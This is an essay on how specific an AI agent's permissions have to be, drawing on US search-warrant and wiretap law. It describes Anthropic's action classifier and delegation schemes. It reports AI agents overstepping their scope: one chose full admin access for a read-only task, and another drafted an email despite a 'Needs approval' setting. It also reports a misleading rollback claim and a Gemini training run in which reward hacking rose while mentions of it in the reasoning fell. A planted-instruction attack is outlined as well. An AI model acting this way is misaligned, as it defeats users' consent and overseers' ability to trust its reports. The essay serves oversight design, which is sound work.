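The best argument for a narrow reading of a request is that its mistakes are easier to correct. If an agent does too little, the user can ask for more, but if it deletes too much, the loss may be permanent. A narrow reading also makes the agent more predictable and leaves it less room to rationalise a convenient shortcut as what the user intended.

However, reading a request too strictly defeats the purpose of having an agent. Someone who asks for help with a failing payroll system doesn't want to approve each file the agent opens, and if the agent's questions delay the repair, employees are paid late. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested a classifier that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. Of the versions tested, this one missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked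 for.

An agent can avoid much of this problem by reading a request broadly when it prepares and narrowly when it acts. For the branches, it could do all the checking and copying first, then ask the user a single question about a list of specific branches. This works less well for a long job with hundreds of consequential steps, or when the user is asleep.

It also requires the agent to recognise which of its actions are consequential. The cases Anthropic's classifier missed are mildly encouraging, because it usually did identify the action as consequential. A simpler rule might therefore work better than asking a model whether the user's consent covers a dangerous action. The agent could go ahead only if the user had named that action and its target, and otherwise ask. Under this rule, the agent would have asked before overwriting the pull request's history, but it would also have to ask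 a user who said "get this merged, whatever it takes" and meant it.

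## How specific a permission must be

If an agent may act only when its user has named the action and its target, someone has to decide how exactly they must be named. "Delete the branch old-login from the shared server" is exact enough, "clean up" is too vague, and many instructions fall in between. US courts have faced the same problem when applying the particularity rule to search warrants.

### What a warrant has to describe

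The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Marron v. United States* (1927). Prohibition agents had a warrant to search an illegal bar in San Francisco and seize liquor and the equipment for making it, but they also took a ledger and some bills. The Supreme Court wrote that "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant" when it comes to what to take. The warrant therefore didn't cover the ledger, but the government could still use it as evidence because the agents found it while making a lawful arrest.

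No court could enforce that sentence literally, because officers always have to judge whether what they find matches the description. Granick's *Making Warrants Great Again* describes a more flexible rule. The detail a warrant needs depends on the kind of crime and on what the police know or ought to know, and the description must let an officer tell what it covers. By this test, "branches whose work is already in the main program" is a usable description because the agent can check it against the records, while "old branches" is usable only if the team has agreed on what counts as old.

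In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a search warrant was invalid because it did not describe the things to be seized. Jeff Groh, a federal agent, had listed grenades, a rocket launcher and other illegal weapons in his application to search a Montana ranch. But in the space for those items on the warrant itself, he described the house. A magistrate signed the warrant, and the search found no illegal weapons. The Court let the family who lived there sue Groh. The list in his application did not make the warrant valid, because the warrant neither repeated it nor referred to it, so nothing in writing showed that the magistrate had approved a search for every item.

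An agent can make Groh's mistake by drafting a careful plan that lists three branches and then asking the user only "Proceed with cleanup?" The user's yes covers what the question described. If the plan was not part of the question, nobody can show later that the user approved it.

The Court has been more forgiving about honest mistakes of fact. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant for Lawrence McWebb's third-floor apartment. They had visited the building and checked with the utility company, which listed the third floor under McWebb's name. But the floor had two apartments, and the officers found heroin in the other one, Harold Garrison's, before they noticed. The Court upheld the search because the mistake was reasonable, but the officers had to stop as soon as they learned of it. Similarly, an agent may have good reason to think a branch contains only its user's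 work. If it then finds a colleague's changes there, it should stop, even though the user named that branch.

A description can also be clear and still cover too much. Lawyers call this overbreadth, and Granick notes that people often confuse it with a lack of particularity. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of search warrants in Utah, describes one that let police search "all persons found to reside at the residence", although the evidence pointed only to the person who paid for the internet connection. An agent's list of two hundred branches to delete can have the same fault if the agent has grounds for deleting only ten of them.

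Another Utah warrant was not specific enough about what the police could seize. An officer wanted to search a phone for evidence of drug offences, and he or the software entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the form's field for the premises. The judge approved the warrant in 39 seconds and apparently let the system copy the officer's entries into it. It authorised the seizure of a "rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The four sentences of facts in the officer's affidavit named someone, but the warrant named neither a person nor a place. Read literally, it let the police take any phone that fitted the description. *Unwarranted Warrants?* calls the error probably harmless, because the officer knew whose phone he wanted. But that made the warrant's limits depend on his good faith, and a warrant is supposed to limit the police without relying on it. A permission has the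 same weakness if an agent writes it for itself and the user accepts it without reading it.

### Wiretaps: necessity, time limits and minimisation

Police searching a house for a rifle can look only in places large enough to hold one. Investigators who tap a telephone have no such limit, since they hear everything said on the line. An agent that searches a mailbox for one invoice is in much the same position as the investigators.

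In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let police eavesdrop for two months at a time without specifying a crime or the conversations they were after. Police could also keep listening after they had heard what they wanted. The Court thought particularity mattered more for eavesdropping than for other searches because eavesdropping intrudes so widely.

Congress passed a federal wiretap statute the next year. It requires investigators to identify in their application the suspected crime, the telephone line, the kind of conversation and, if they know it, the person. They must also explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous, a condition lawyers call necessity. The tap must end once they have obtained what they sought, and after thirty days at the latest unless a judge grants an extension on a fresh application.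 While it runs, they must intercept as little unrelated conversation as possible, which is known as minimisation.

Minimisation is the hardest of these conditions to enforce. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents listened to practically every call on a tapped line, though only about 40% concerned drugs. The Supreme Court still found no violation, partly because many of the other calls were very short or ambiguous, so the agents could hardly have known in time which to skip.

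An agent's action is necessary only if nothing less drastic would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the choice because the role was broader than the request. A test of usefulness alone would have allowed it, since the role would have provided the requested access.

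Minimisation may be easier for software than for a person listening through headphones. An agent can search a mailbox for the supplier's name and open only the messages that match, or a separate program can do the filtering so that the agent never receives the rest. Granick cites a Pennsylvania case in which police did something similar. Their warrant covered all the computer hardware in a house, but they scanned the devices on the spot and took only those that held the file-sharing program used in the crime.

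### Geofence warrants and *Chatrie*

A geofence warrant starts from a place and a time, because the police have no suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned one such warrant. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Video showed him approaching with what looked like a phone at his ear, but the police learned little else. Google then stored the movements of more than 500 million people who had switched on its Location History feature. The feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. A magistrate granted a three-step warrant.

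1. Google would supply the locations, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. The police would shorten the list, and Google would show where the remaining phones had gone over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. The police would shorten the list again, and Google would give them the names and phone numbers of the users who were left.

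One of the three users on the last list, Okello Chatrie, had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

On 29 June 2026, the Court held, six to three, that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six that people can reasonably expect such records to stay private, even if a company holds them and the police ask for only two hours' worth. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit appeals court to consider whether each step was particular enough and supported by probable cause. The trial court had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but had admitted the evidence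 because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled on the warrant at once. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), she objected that no judge supervised the narrowing and that Google and the police had too much discretion. The magistrate had set the circle and the hour, but the police decided whom to follow beyond the circle and whom to name, with few criteria to guide them.

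Chatrie's own objection went further, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains. He argued that Google had to look through all 500 million users to find the few inside the circle, much as if police had opened every safe deposit box in a bank because one held contraband. The Fifth Circuit appeals court agrees and calls geofence warrants "modern-day general warrants". If this view is right, a geofence warrant is invalid however precisely it describes the circle.

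The Fourth Circuit had not ruled by 20 October 2026, when Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled a hearing. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad. Even if it does, Chatrie may gain nothing, because the good-faith rule could still let the evidence in. Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants, though other companies still collect location data.

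Jackson's objection applies closely to agents, because an instruction such as "find the abandoned branches and delete them" has the same structure as the warrant. The user sets a starting area, and the agent decides which branches within it count as abandoned and deletes them. Listing the branches is harmless, whereas in *Chatrie* even the first step exposed people's movements. But the user should approve the list before the agent deletes anything, just as Jackson wanted a judge to control the choice of whom to follow and name.

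### One command, one task or a whole programming language

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can approve a single command or write an allow rule for a class of commands. The narrowest permission covers one exact command, such as one that deletes the branch old-login from the shared server. This permission is easy to check, but approving an exact command doesn't always determine what it will affect. A command that deletes every branch matching "old-*" will also delete matching branches that colleagues create between the approval and the run. Similarly, a rule that lets the agent run the script cleanup.sh doesn't limit what the script does if the agent may also edit it.

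A permission for one task, such as "remove the branches already merged into the main program", lets the agent choose the commands. It can still apply if the agent changes its method, and people normally delegate to one another this way. But its limits depend on how the agent interprets the task, and a program that checks commands against a list can't enforce them.

A rule such as "python:*" allows any command that begins with the name of the programming language Python. The rule names one program but doesn't limit what that program does or what it acts on. Since a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs, the rule permits nearly everything the user's own account can do.

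Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that were practically as broad. Anthropic doesn't state which group these two figures are shares of. If it is all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If it is only those who had written a rule, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

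Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to stress how badly users manage permissions. But the figures come from settings files, which record what users allowed, rather than from a survey. In the new mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to let it run arbitrary code. The rule stays in the settings file and takes effect again if the user switches modes, perhaps long after forgetting it.

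### Rules that users write for themselves

Some objections to general warrants apply only weakly to a user's own allow rules, because he can consent to risks to his own files. If he has backups and his computer holds nothing that belongs to anyone else, even the broadest rule may be a sensible way to save time.

But a programmer's computer usually holds the passwords and keys to shared servers, customer data and company accounts. A rule that permits every command also permits the commands that use those keys, so the user is giving permission over things that aren't his. The objections about unnamed targets and unchecked discretion then apply in full.

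The complaint about permissions that never end applies even to the user's own files, because a forgotten rule keeps approving deletions he has never considered. Consent to a police search can be withdrawn. Granick describes a Maryland case, *State v. McDonnell* (2023), in which a man let police copy his laptop's hard drive, then withdrew his consent before they had examined the copy. The state's highest court held that the data on the copy were still private, even though the police had obtained it lawfully. A user should likewise be able to withdraw a rule, and doing so should stop any work the agent has queued but not carried out.

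Users also need some idea of what they are consenting to. A user who accepts "python:*" to run one test may not realise that he has allowed the agent to do nearly everything. The software could warn him when he saves the rule, or offer a rule that covers only that test. If a company's product makes the broad rule the easiest choice, the company has a weak case for blaming him afterwards.

### Technical ways to narrow a permission

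A written limit works only if the agent follows it or something else enforces it. Developers usually enforce limits with credentials, the digital keys an agent uses to prove to a service that it may do something. Under OAuth, the most widely used standard, a user gives an application a token that covers certain "scopes", such as reading a calendar, without handing over a password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in using OAuth for agents. A token's contents stay fixed after the service issues it, and OAuth is poorly suited to an agent that passes work to another agent, which may pass it on again.

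Ibrahim and Li propose that the system record each delegation and its conditions, and check that record every time an agent acts. Permissions must narrow as they pass from one agent to the next, a property known as attenuation. Suppose a user lets a coding agent edit one repository until six o'clock, and that agent asks a second one to file a bug report. The first agent may let the second read one folder for ten minutes, for example, but it can never grant more than it has itself. The system traces each action back through the chain of delegations to the user, and refuses the action if any delegation does not allow it. Under such a system, Pew could not have handed his whole writ of assistance to Ware unless the court had allowed him to. Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules have the intended logical properties and measured their speed on large artificial examples. They did not test whether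 people would set sensible limits, and if the first permission covers everything, later ones can still be very broad even though they are narrower.

Developers can limit a permission to a task, such as "book this trip", or to specific resources, such as the files, accounts or servers that the agent may access. Ibrahim and Li favour limiting resources, because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. A service can also enforce a resource limit without information about the agent's purpose. But an agent with permission to change a repository can usually delete its branches as well as improve its code, so the permission for a consequential action should name the action too.

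*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting such limits into a signed credential that identifies the user, the agent and what the user has allowed. Any service that receives the credential can check the signature and refuse a request outside the limits. For example, a user who wants an agent to buy a flight could type his card number and a budget into its instructions, but then his money would be protected only if the agent obeyed. It would be safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. The paper also suggests separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could refuse to let an agent use business documents to fill in a personal form.

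Signed payment mandates apply this idea to shopping. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs a cart mandate that fixes the goods and the price. A user who will be away when the agent buys something signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The merchant and the payment company can check the signature. A shop that required a signed mandate would have stopped Operator from buying the $31 eggs, because the journalist had asked the agent only to find some and had signed nothing. A mandate protects a user less if he signs a limit of $500 when he means to spend $50, because the signature proves that he agreed to the limit even if he wasn't paying attention.

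Expiry dates are simple to add, but a permission can become outdated before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of the agent's authority and then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats the order as already approved would still send it to the market. Shajari's system checks the version just before the trade and rejects the old approval. The system can also restore authority when conditions improve, but never beyond a ceiling the principal has set. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, and a real service would have to support the final check.

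When a permission expires, the agent may still have copies of what it accessed. Granick reports that the FBI appears to have loaded the raw results of an email warrant into a searchable database and searched them hundreds of times in ways the warrant had not authorised, including for other investigations. An agent with an hour's access to a mailbox may likewise keep its contents in notes for later sessions, so the permission should also specify what the agent must delete.

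### What existing permission systems offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It checked whether each system demanded little effort from the user, stated permissions precisely enough for formal analysis, and enforced them by fixed rules, so that the same request always gets the same answer. Twelve systems aimed at low effort, eleven had formally precise permissions and twelve had fixed enforcement, but none fully combined the three. The systems that aimed at low effort often let users write rules in ordinary language or had an AI model guess them, which makes precision hard to achieve.

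Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about permissions that never end, though it may be partly because papers describing a new mechanism omitted routine settings.

The five commercial agents in the survey were better at letting users change permissions but had other faults. Most of them either asked the user constantly or let an AI model decide, with little sign of how it did so. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval", and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw its access to a folder during a session. ChatGPT asked before every action that its permissions covered, but Michael and Roesner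 found no way to set permissions in agent mode, where it controlled a remote browser. They ran these tests in May and June 2026 and could observe the products only from outside. Anthropic announced in October that an automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so some details will have changed.

Creating a draft is harmless, and most users would want an agent to do it without asking. The "Needs approval" label was the problem, because a user who reads it will expect the agent to ask first and may let the agent keep access they would otherwise have removed.

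### A specific permission for the branches

Shajari lists several aspects of an agent's authority that a principal can limit separately, including resources, amounts, delegation and obligations. Suppose the user who wanted to "clean up old branches" maintains the repository, and the team's rules let him delete merged branches. After checking the records, the agent could ask him to approve this:

| Field | Entry | What it guards against |
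|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | This user, through this session of the agent | Another agent using the permission |
| Action | Delete branches and change nothing else | Overwriting the history of other work |
| Place | The team's repository on the shared server | Confusing the server with the user's own copy |
| Targets | old-login, test-banner and fix-typo | A pattern that matches too much |
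| Condition | Each branch is unchanged since the user saw this list | Losing work that a colleague has just added |
| Precaution | Save a copy of all three first and keep it for 90 days | A mistake nobody can undo |
| Delegation | None | The agent handing the job to another |
| Expiry | When the three are gone, or at 6 p.m. today | Reuse next month |
| Report | What the agent deleted, what it skipped and where the copies are | Losses that nobody notices |

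The user has to read only three names and a few lines, since the agent fills in the form and can reuse the same defaults. The agent's request should give the grounds for deletion, such as the date each branch was merged, so that the user can weigh them. The agent must also show the user all of this when it asks, or it repeats Groh's mistake.

Software can enforce some of these fields. Git, which manages the branches, can refuse to delete a branch that has changed since a recorded point, much as Shajari's system rejects an outdated order. Code-hosting services issue keys that can usually limit an agent to one repository but not to three branches within it, so a separate program would have to check each deletion against the list.

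A general instruction to tidy up is enough permission to delete a branch that exists only on the user's computer and whose work is already in the main program, because the user could recreate it in seconds.

### When the plan changes

The main argument against requiring specific permissions is that nobody can write them in advance when the work depends on what the agent finds. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a failing payroll system doesn't know which files are at fault, and neither does the agent. Each discovery changes the plan, and if each change needs a new permission, the programmer has to keep answering prompts. He will eventually write "python:*", which allows any Python command, to make them stop, so requiring narrow permissions can lead users to grant very broad ones.

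Much of this burden disappears if only consequential actions need a specific permission. The payroll agent can try ten different repairs in a test copy under one broad permission. It needs a specific permission to install a repair on the live system, and by then it knows what the repair is. The detail a warrant needs likewise depends on what the police know, so the law doesn't require details that nobody has yet.

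Under the wiretap statute, investigators who need more time apply for an extension instead of starting the investigation again. An agent can handle later changes in a similar way. If it finds a fourth old branch, it can ask the user to add that one name and show him only what has changed. It can also collect such additions and ask once at the end, if waiting does no harm.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve single steps. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans and are willing to refuse them, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in a plan, because many probably just wanted a different design. The plan would also have to name the consequential actions and their targets, or approving it would be no more specific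 than telling the agent to "clean up".

These methods work less well for a long job with many consequential steps, each of which reveals the next, such as moving a company's live databases to a new provider overnight. The user can approve the order of the moves, a limit on how much data may be in transit at once, and a condition that the old copy stays intact until he has checked the new one, but he can't approve a response to a fault that no one foresaw. If such a fault occurs, an agent with a narrow permission has to restore the old system and wait, and the company loses a night's work.

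## Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

An agent that asks to delete three branches can give the date each was merged into the main branch. The user can judge whether those dates justify the deletion, but usually has only the agent's word that they are correct. Judges who review warrant applications have much the same problem. They hear only from the police, because a suspect who knew about the search could destroy the evidence. Nobody present therefore has a reason to point out errors or omissions in the affidavit.

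### The oath and *Franks v. Delaware*

An officer who lies in a sworn affidavit risks prosecution for perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) dealt with what a defendant can do about such a lie. In March 1976 a woman in Dover, Delaware, told police that a man with a knife had assaulted her at home, and she described his clothes. Two detectives swore that they had personally spoken to two people at the youth centre where Jerome Franks worked, and that Franks usually dressed that way. They got a search warrant and found similar clothes and a knife in his apartment. Franks's lawyer offered to show that the detectives had never interviewed either person. The Delaware courts refused to hear this because state law barred defendants from disputing the truth of a sworn affidavit.

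The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the oath requirement assumes a "truthful showing", which doesn't mean that every fact must be correct. Police often work in a hurry and rely on informants, so an affidavit is truthful if the officer believes it or has good reason to accept it. To get a hearing, a defendant must point to a specific false statement, offer evidence such as sworn statements from witnesses, and allege that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. The judge then disregards the disputed passage, and if the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause, the warrant stands. Otherwise the defendant gets his hearing, and if he proves the lie or the recklessness by a preponderance of the evidence, the prosecution can't use what the search produced.

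These conditions keep defendants from disputing every affidavit, but they give no remedy for carelessness. The Court acknowledged that when police are merely negligent in checking their facts, the magistrate is the citizen's only protection. This gap is large for agents, because an agent that honestly misreads a branch's history can still cause a colleague to lose work.

### The Carter Page applications

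Sworn applications can badly mislead a court even when most of the people who prepared them did not intend to deceive. In 2016 the FBI applied under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. Such applications go to a special court that hears only the government. Targets of ordinary warrants can sometimes challenge them later, but no target had challenged this court's orders. Four different judges approved four successive applications, which together covered about eleven months.

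FBI policy required every factual statement in such an application to be "scrupulously accurate". In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2019), the Justice Department's inspector general reported seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last.

Many of the errors in the FBI's applications were omissions. The applications cited Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers, but not that he had told another US agency about some of them, or that the agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. They included remarks by Page that fitted the FBI's theory and left out his denials. They also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer, and described his earlier work as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to Steele's FBI handler, other evidence had confirmed only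 some of that work, and no prosecutor had used it in court. In a January 2017 interview, Steele's main source contradicted important parts of his reports. The last two applications mentioned the interview but said only that the source had been "truthful and cooperative", which made it look as if the source had confirmed the reports.

Before signing the last application, the FBI agent asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the agency's email and sent it to him, and he signed. The oath did little good here because the agent believed what he was signing. In *Franks*, the Supreme Court had noted that police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a colleague who doesn't know it is false.

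Horowitz found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications, but he did not find their explanations satisfactory. Some told him they had not seen why a fact was relevant or had not thought it significant. He concluded that they may have weighed the evidence themselves when they should have left that to the Department's lawyers and the court. Senior officials gave the first application more scrutiny than usual, but they could consider only what the investigators had passed on. The FBI's procedure for verifying facts also had a weakness. An agent could verify an informant's claim by showing only that the informant had made it, without finding a second source.

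Horowitz did not say whether the judges would have refused complete and accurate applications. His later audit suggests that the errors were not limited to one politically charged case. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reports that the audit found errors in all 29 applications it sampled, although this count doesn't show how serious they were.

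### Reasons that did not drive the choice

An agent's oath would mean little because the agent doesn't face prison for lying. It can get its facts wrong, as Replit's agent did when it told a founder that a rollback would not work. It can also give true facts that had nothing to do with its choice. Suppose an agent picks three branches because their names look old. When the user asks why, it looks up when the branches were merged into the main program and gives those dates as its reason. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, so this explanation is unfaithful.

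For a single deletion, it may not matter that the names first drew the agent's attention, provided it looked up the dates before acting and the dates and the user's request are enough to justify the deletion. But an agent that looks for reasons after it has chosen may report only the ones that help, much as the Page applications quoted the remarks that fitted the FBI's theory. The reviewer may also come to trust the agent because it seems to go by dates, and the agent may go by names again next time.

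Google measured something similar during training. A model in training receives a score for each attempt at a task, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly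 constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and thought it was improving.

This small run did not feed into any product, and it concerned shortcuts in training, not requests for permission. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. The result is mainly a warning against penalising or rewarding reasons for how they look, and Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning. A justification addressed to a reviewer would be harder to protect, because its purpose is to win approval. Training an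 agent to get as many approvals as possible would reward persuasive reasons whether or not they were true.

### Reviewing the action without the argument

Anthropic designed its approval classifier to assess an agent's actions without the agent's arguments for them, to keep those arguments from influencing its decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system first removes everything else the agent wrote and the results its tools returned. In the branch case, the classifier would receive "clean up old branches" and the command to delete them, but no assurance from the agent that the branches were abandoned.

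Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, or that it definitely owns what it is about to delete. Either claim could be an honest mistake. Anthropic also removes tool results because they may contain text planted by an attacker. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never sees the file, but it does see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the action.

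Anthropic also tested versions of the classifier that saw more or less information. The version that also read the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had gone too far. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Anthropic kept the user's messages because the version without them blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

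The comparison supports Anthropic's choice but doesn't settle the matter. The set contained only 52 cases, and Anthropic gives no figures for the versions it rejected. The fuller version also added both the agent's arguments and the tool results, so the test can't show which of them made it perform worse.

The main drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. A careful agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one. A careless agent may have picked the most similar name, and a confused one may have made up the ID. The classifier receives the same request and command in all three cases, so it has to allow all three or block all three unless the command itself shows that something is wrong. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for protection against planted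 instructions.

After a block, the agent could ask the user to confirm the job number, and the classifier would then read the answer. Anthropic adds that a separate monitor can still read the model's reasoning and might detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. The classifier can stop a harmful action even if nothing in the reasoning looks wrong.

### Facts signed by independent sources

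Another approach is to get the facts from someone other than the agent. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) points out that nobody monitors the thoughts of a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug, but the doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different authority. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same arrangement for agents, using digital signatures. A source signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An agent that carries the statement can't forge or alter it without the secret key.

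The paper's main example is an agent that has finished a new feature and aims to deploy it, which means installing it on the live system. The agent cannot do this itself.

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central program, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks each source on the list for a statement. The source checks its own records and signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time.
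3. The agent hands the statements to the hub, which checks that the signatures are genuine, that each statement carries the right identifier, and that none has expired or is missing.
4. The hub compares the signed findings with a fixed rule and refuses the request unless they satisfy every condition.
5. If they do, the hub either deploys the feature itself or gives the agent a credential for that one action. It also records the decision and the evidence, so that others can check them later.

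| Source | What it reports | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing system | Test results and how much of the code the tests cover | All tests passed, at least 80% covered |
| Code-review system | Approvals and open comments | At least two approvals, no open comments |
| Security scanner | Known weaknesses, by severity | None rated critical or high |

This process does not use the agent's opinion of its own work. In the paper's example, the testing system reports 94.2% coverage regardless of how confident the agent is. The identifier prevents the agent from presenting an approval it obtained for a different deployment.

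Such a system would have caught one of the faults in the Page applications. If the other agency had signed its email and the FBI agent had checked the signature, the inserted words would have made the check fail. The system would also have helped with some of the omissions, because an applicant can't leave out a source's unfavourable answer when the rule requires that source's statement. It would not have helped with facts that nobody thought to put on the list.

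Salfeld-Nebgen admits several limits. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, and a testing system that has been tampered with will sign false results. The FBI's procedure for informants had a similar weakness. Facts can also change between the signature and the action, and an expiry time shortens that interval without removing it. People still have to decide which actions need evidence and write a sensible rule for each. The hub does not check the steps that led to the request, which matters where safety depends on following a set procedure. Collecting the statements takes time and engineering work, so the method doesn't suit routine actions. The paper includes a working prototype but no performance measurements.

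The hub also can't verify that the action is what the principal wanted. A doctor can order a drug for an illegitimate purpose with valid documents. The server that holds the branches could sign statements about who worked on each one, whether its work is already in the main program, and whether a copy exists, but no source could sign a statement that "clean up old branches" meant these three branches.

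Anthropic's classifier has the opposite weakness, because it reads the user's words but can't confirm the facts. Combining the two designs could recover much of the lost provenance. The cluster could sign a statement that job abc123 is this user's only running job. The classifier could then read that statement next to "cancel my job", without reading anything the agent said about it. Neither Anthropic nor Salfeld-Nebgen reports testing this.

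### Justification proofs

In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) propose a "Justification Proof", which is a structured record of the grounds for an action rather than a mathematical proof. The system completes this record before anyone grants the power to act. He and Yu contrast it with an explanation, which may be persuasive but is often impossible to verify. In one of their examples, an agent proposes to shut down a server, and the record replaces the vague claim that the server "appears unused".

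| Field | Entry for shutting down a server |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Shut down this particular server |
| Circumstances | Its traffic, its owner, the services connected to it and any current emergency |
| Policy | The rules on destructive actions and protected equipment |
| Risk | Critical if other services depend on it |
| Limits | This server only, within five minutes, after a last check that it has no traffic |

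The agent only proposes the change. A separate program gathers the circumstances from the company's own records and fills in the rest. Several evaluators then judge the same record. The prototype had seven, which checked matters such as policy, dependencies and likely effects. One of them could refer the case to a person. A high-risk change needed four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. If the evaluators approve the change, the agent gets a temporary credential that can't exceed the limits in the last row.

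He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,400 of which they had made unsafe. The prototype blocked every unsafe request or referred it for further review. A simpler check against the written policy let 336 of them through because its information was out of date or incomplete. He and Yu acknowledge that the prototype was enforcing its own rules in scenarios they had designed, and that an unforeseen danger could still get through. The simpler check's failures are more instructive because they suggest that even a sound rule gives bad results when it is applied to out-of-date facts.

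In He and Yu's system, one program assembles the record that every evaluator reads, so if it wrongly lists a busy server as idle, seven evaluators may approve the same mistake. In Salfeld-Nebgen's system, each source signs its own facts, so an error in one need not affect the others. But the hub then applies a fixed rule and can't catch anything the rule leaves out, whereas He and Yu's evaluators can object to anything odd that appears in the record. It would make sense to fill in He and Yu's record with signed facts from separate sources, although the evaluators still might not be independent of one another.

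### Whether the reviewer should read the reasons

A reviewer who reads the agent's reasons may be misled by them, but one who ignores them may block sound actions. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a block does. In the earlier branch example, a wrongful deletion did 200 units of harm and asking the user did 0.5. If ignoring the agent's arguments lets a reviewer stop one more wrongful deletion, the reviewer could block up to 400 sound deletions and still do no worse overall, provided the agent could ask the user each time. That many needless questions would create other problems, but a reviewer can reasonably ignore the arguments when the potential harm is great and the user is available.

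An agent's explanation deserves more weight when blocking its action would do serious harm. If the agent has found the fault in a failing payroll system at three in the morning and nobody is awake to answer, wrongly blocking the repair may leave employees unpaid. It would then be a mistake to ignore a good explanation of why the repair is safe.

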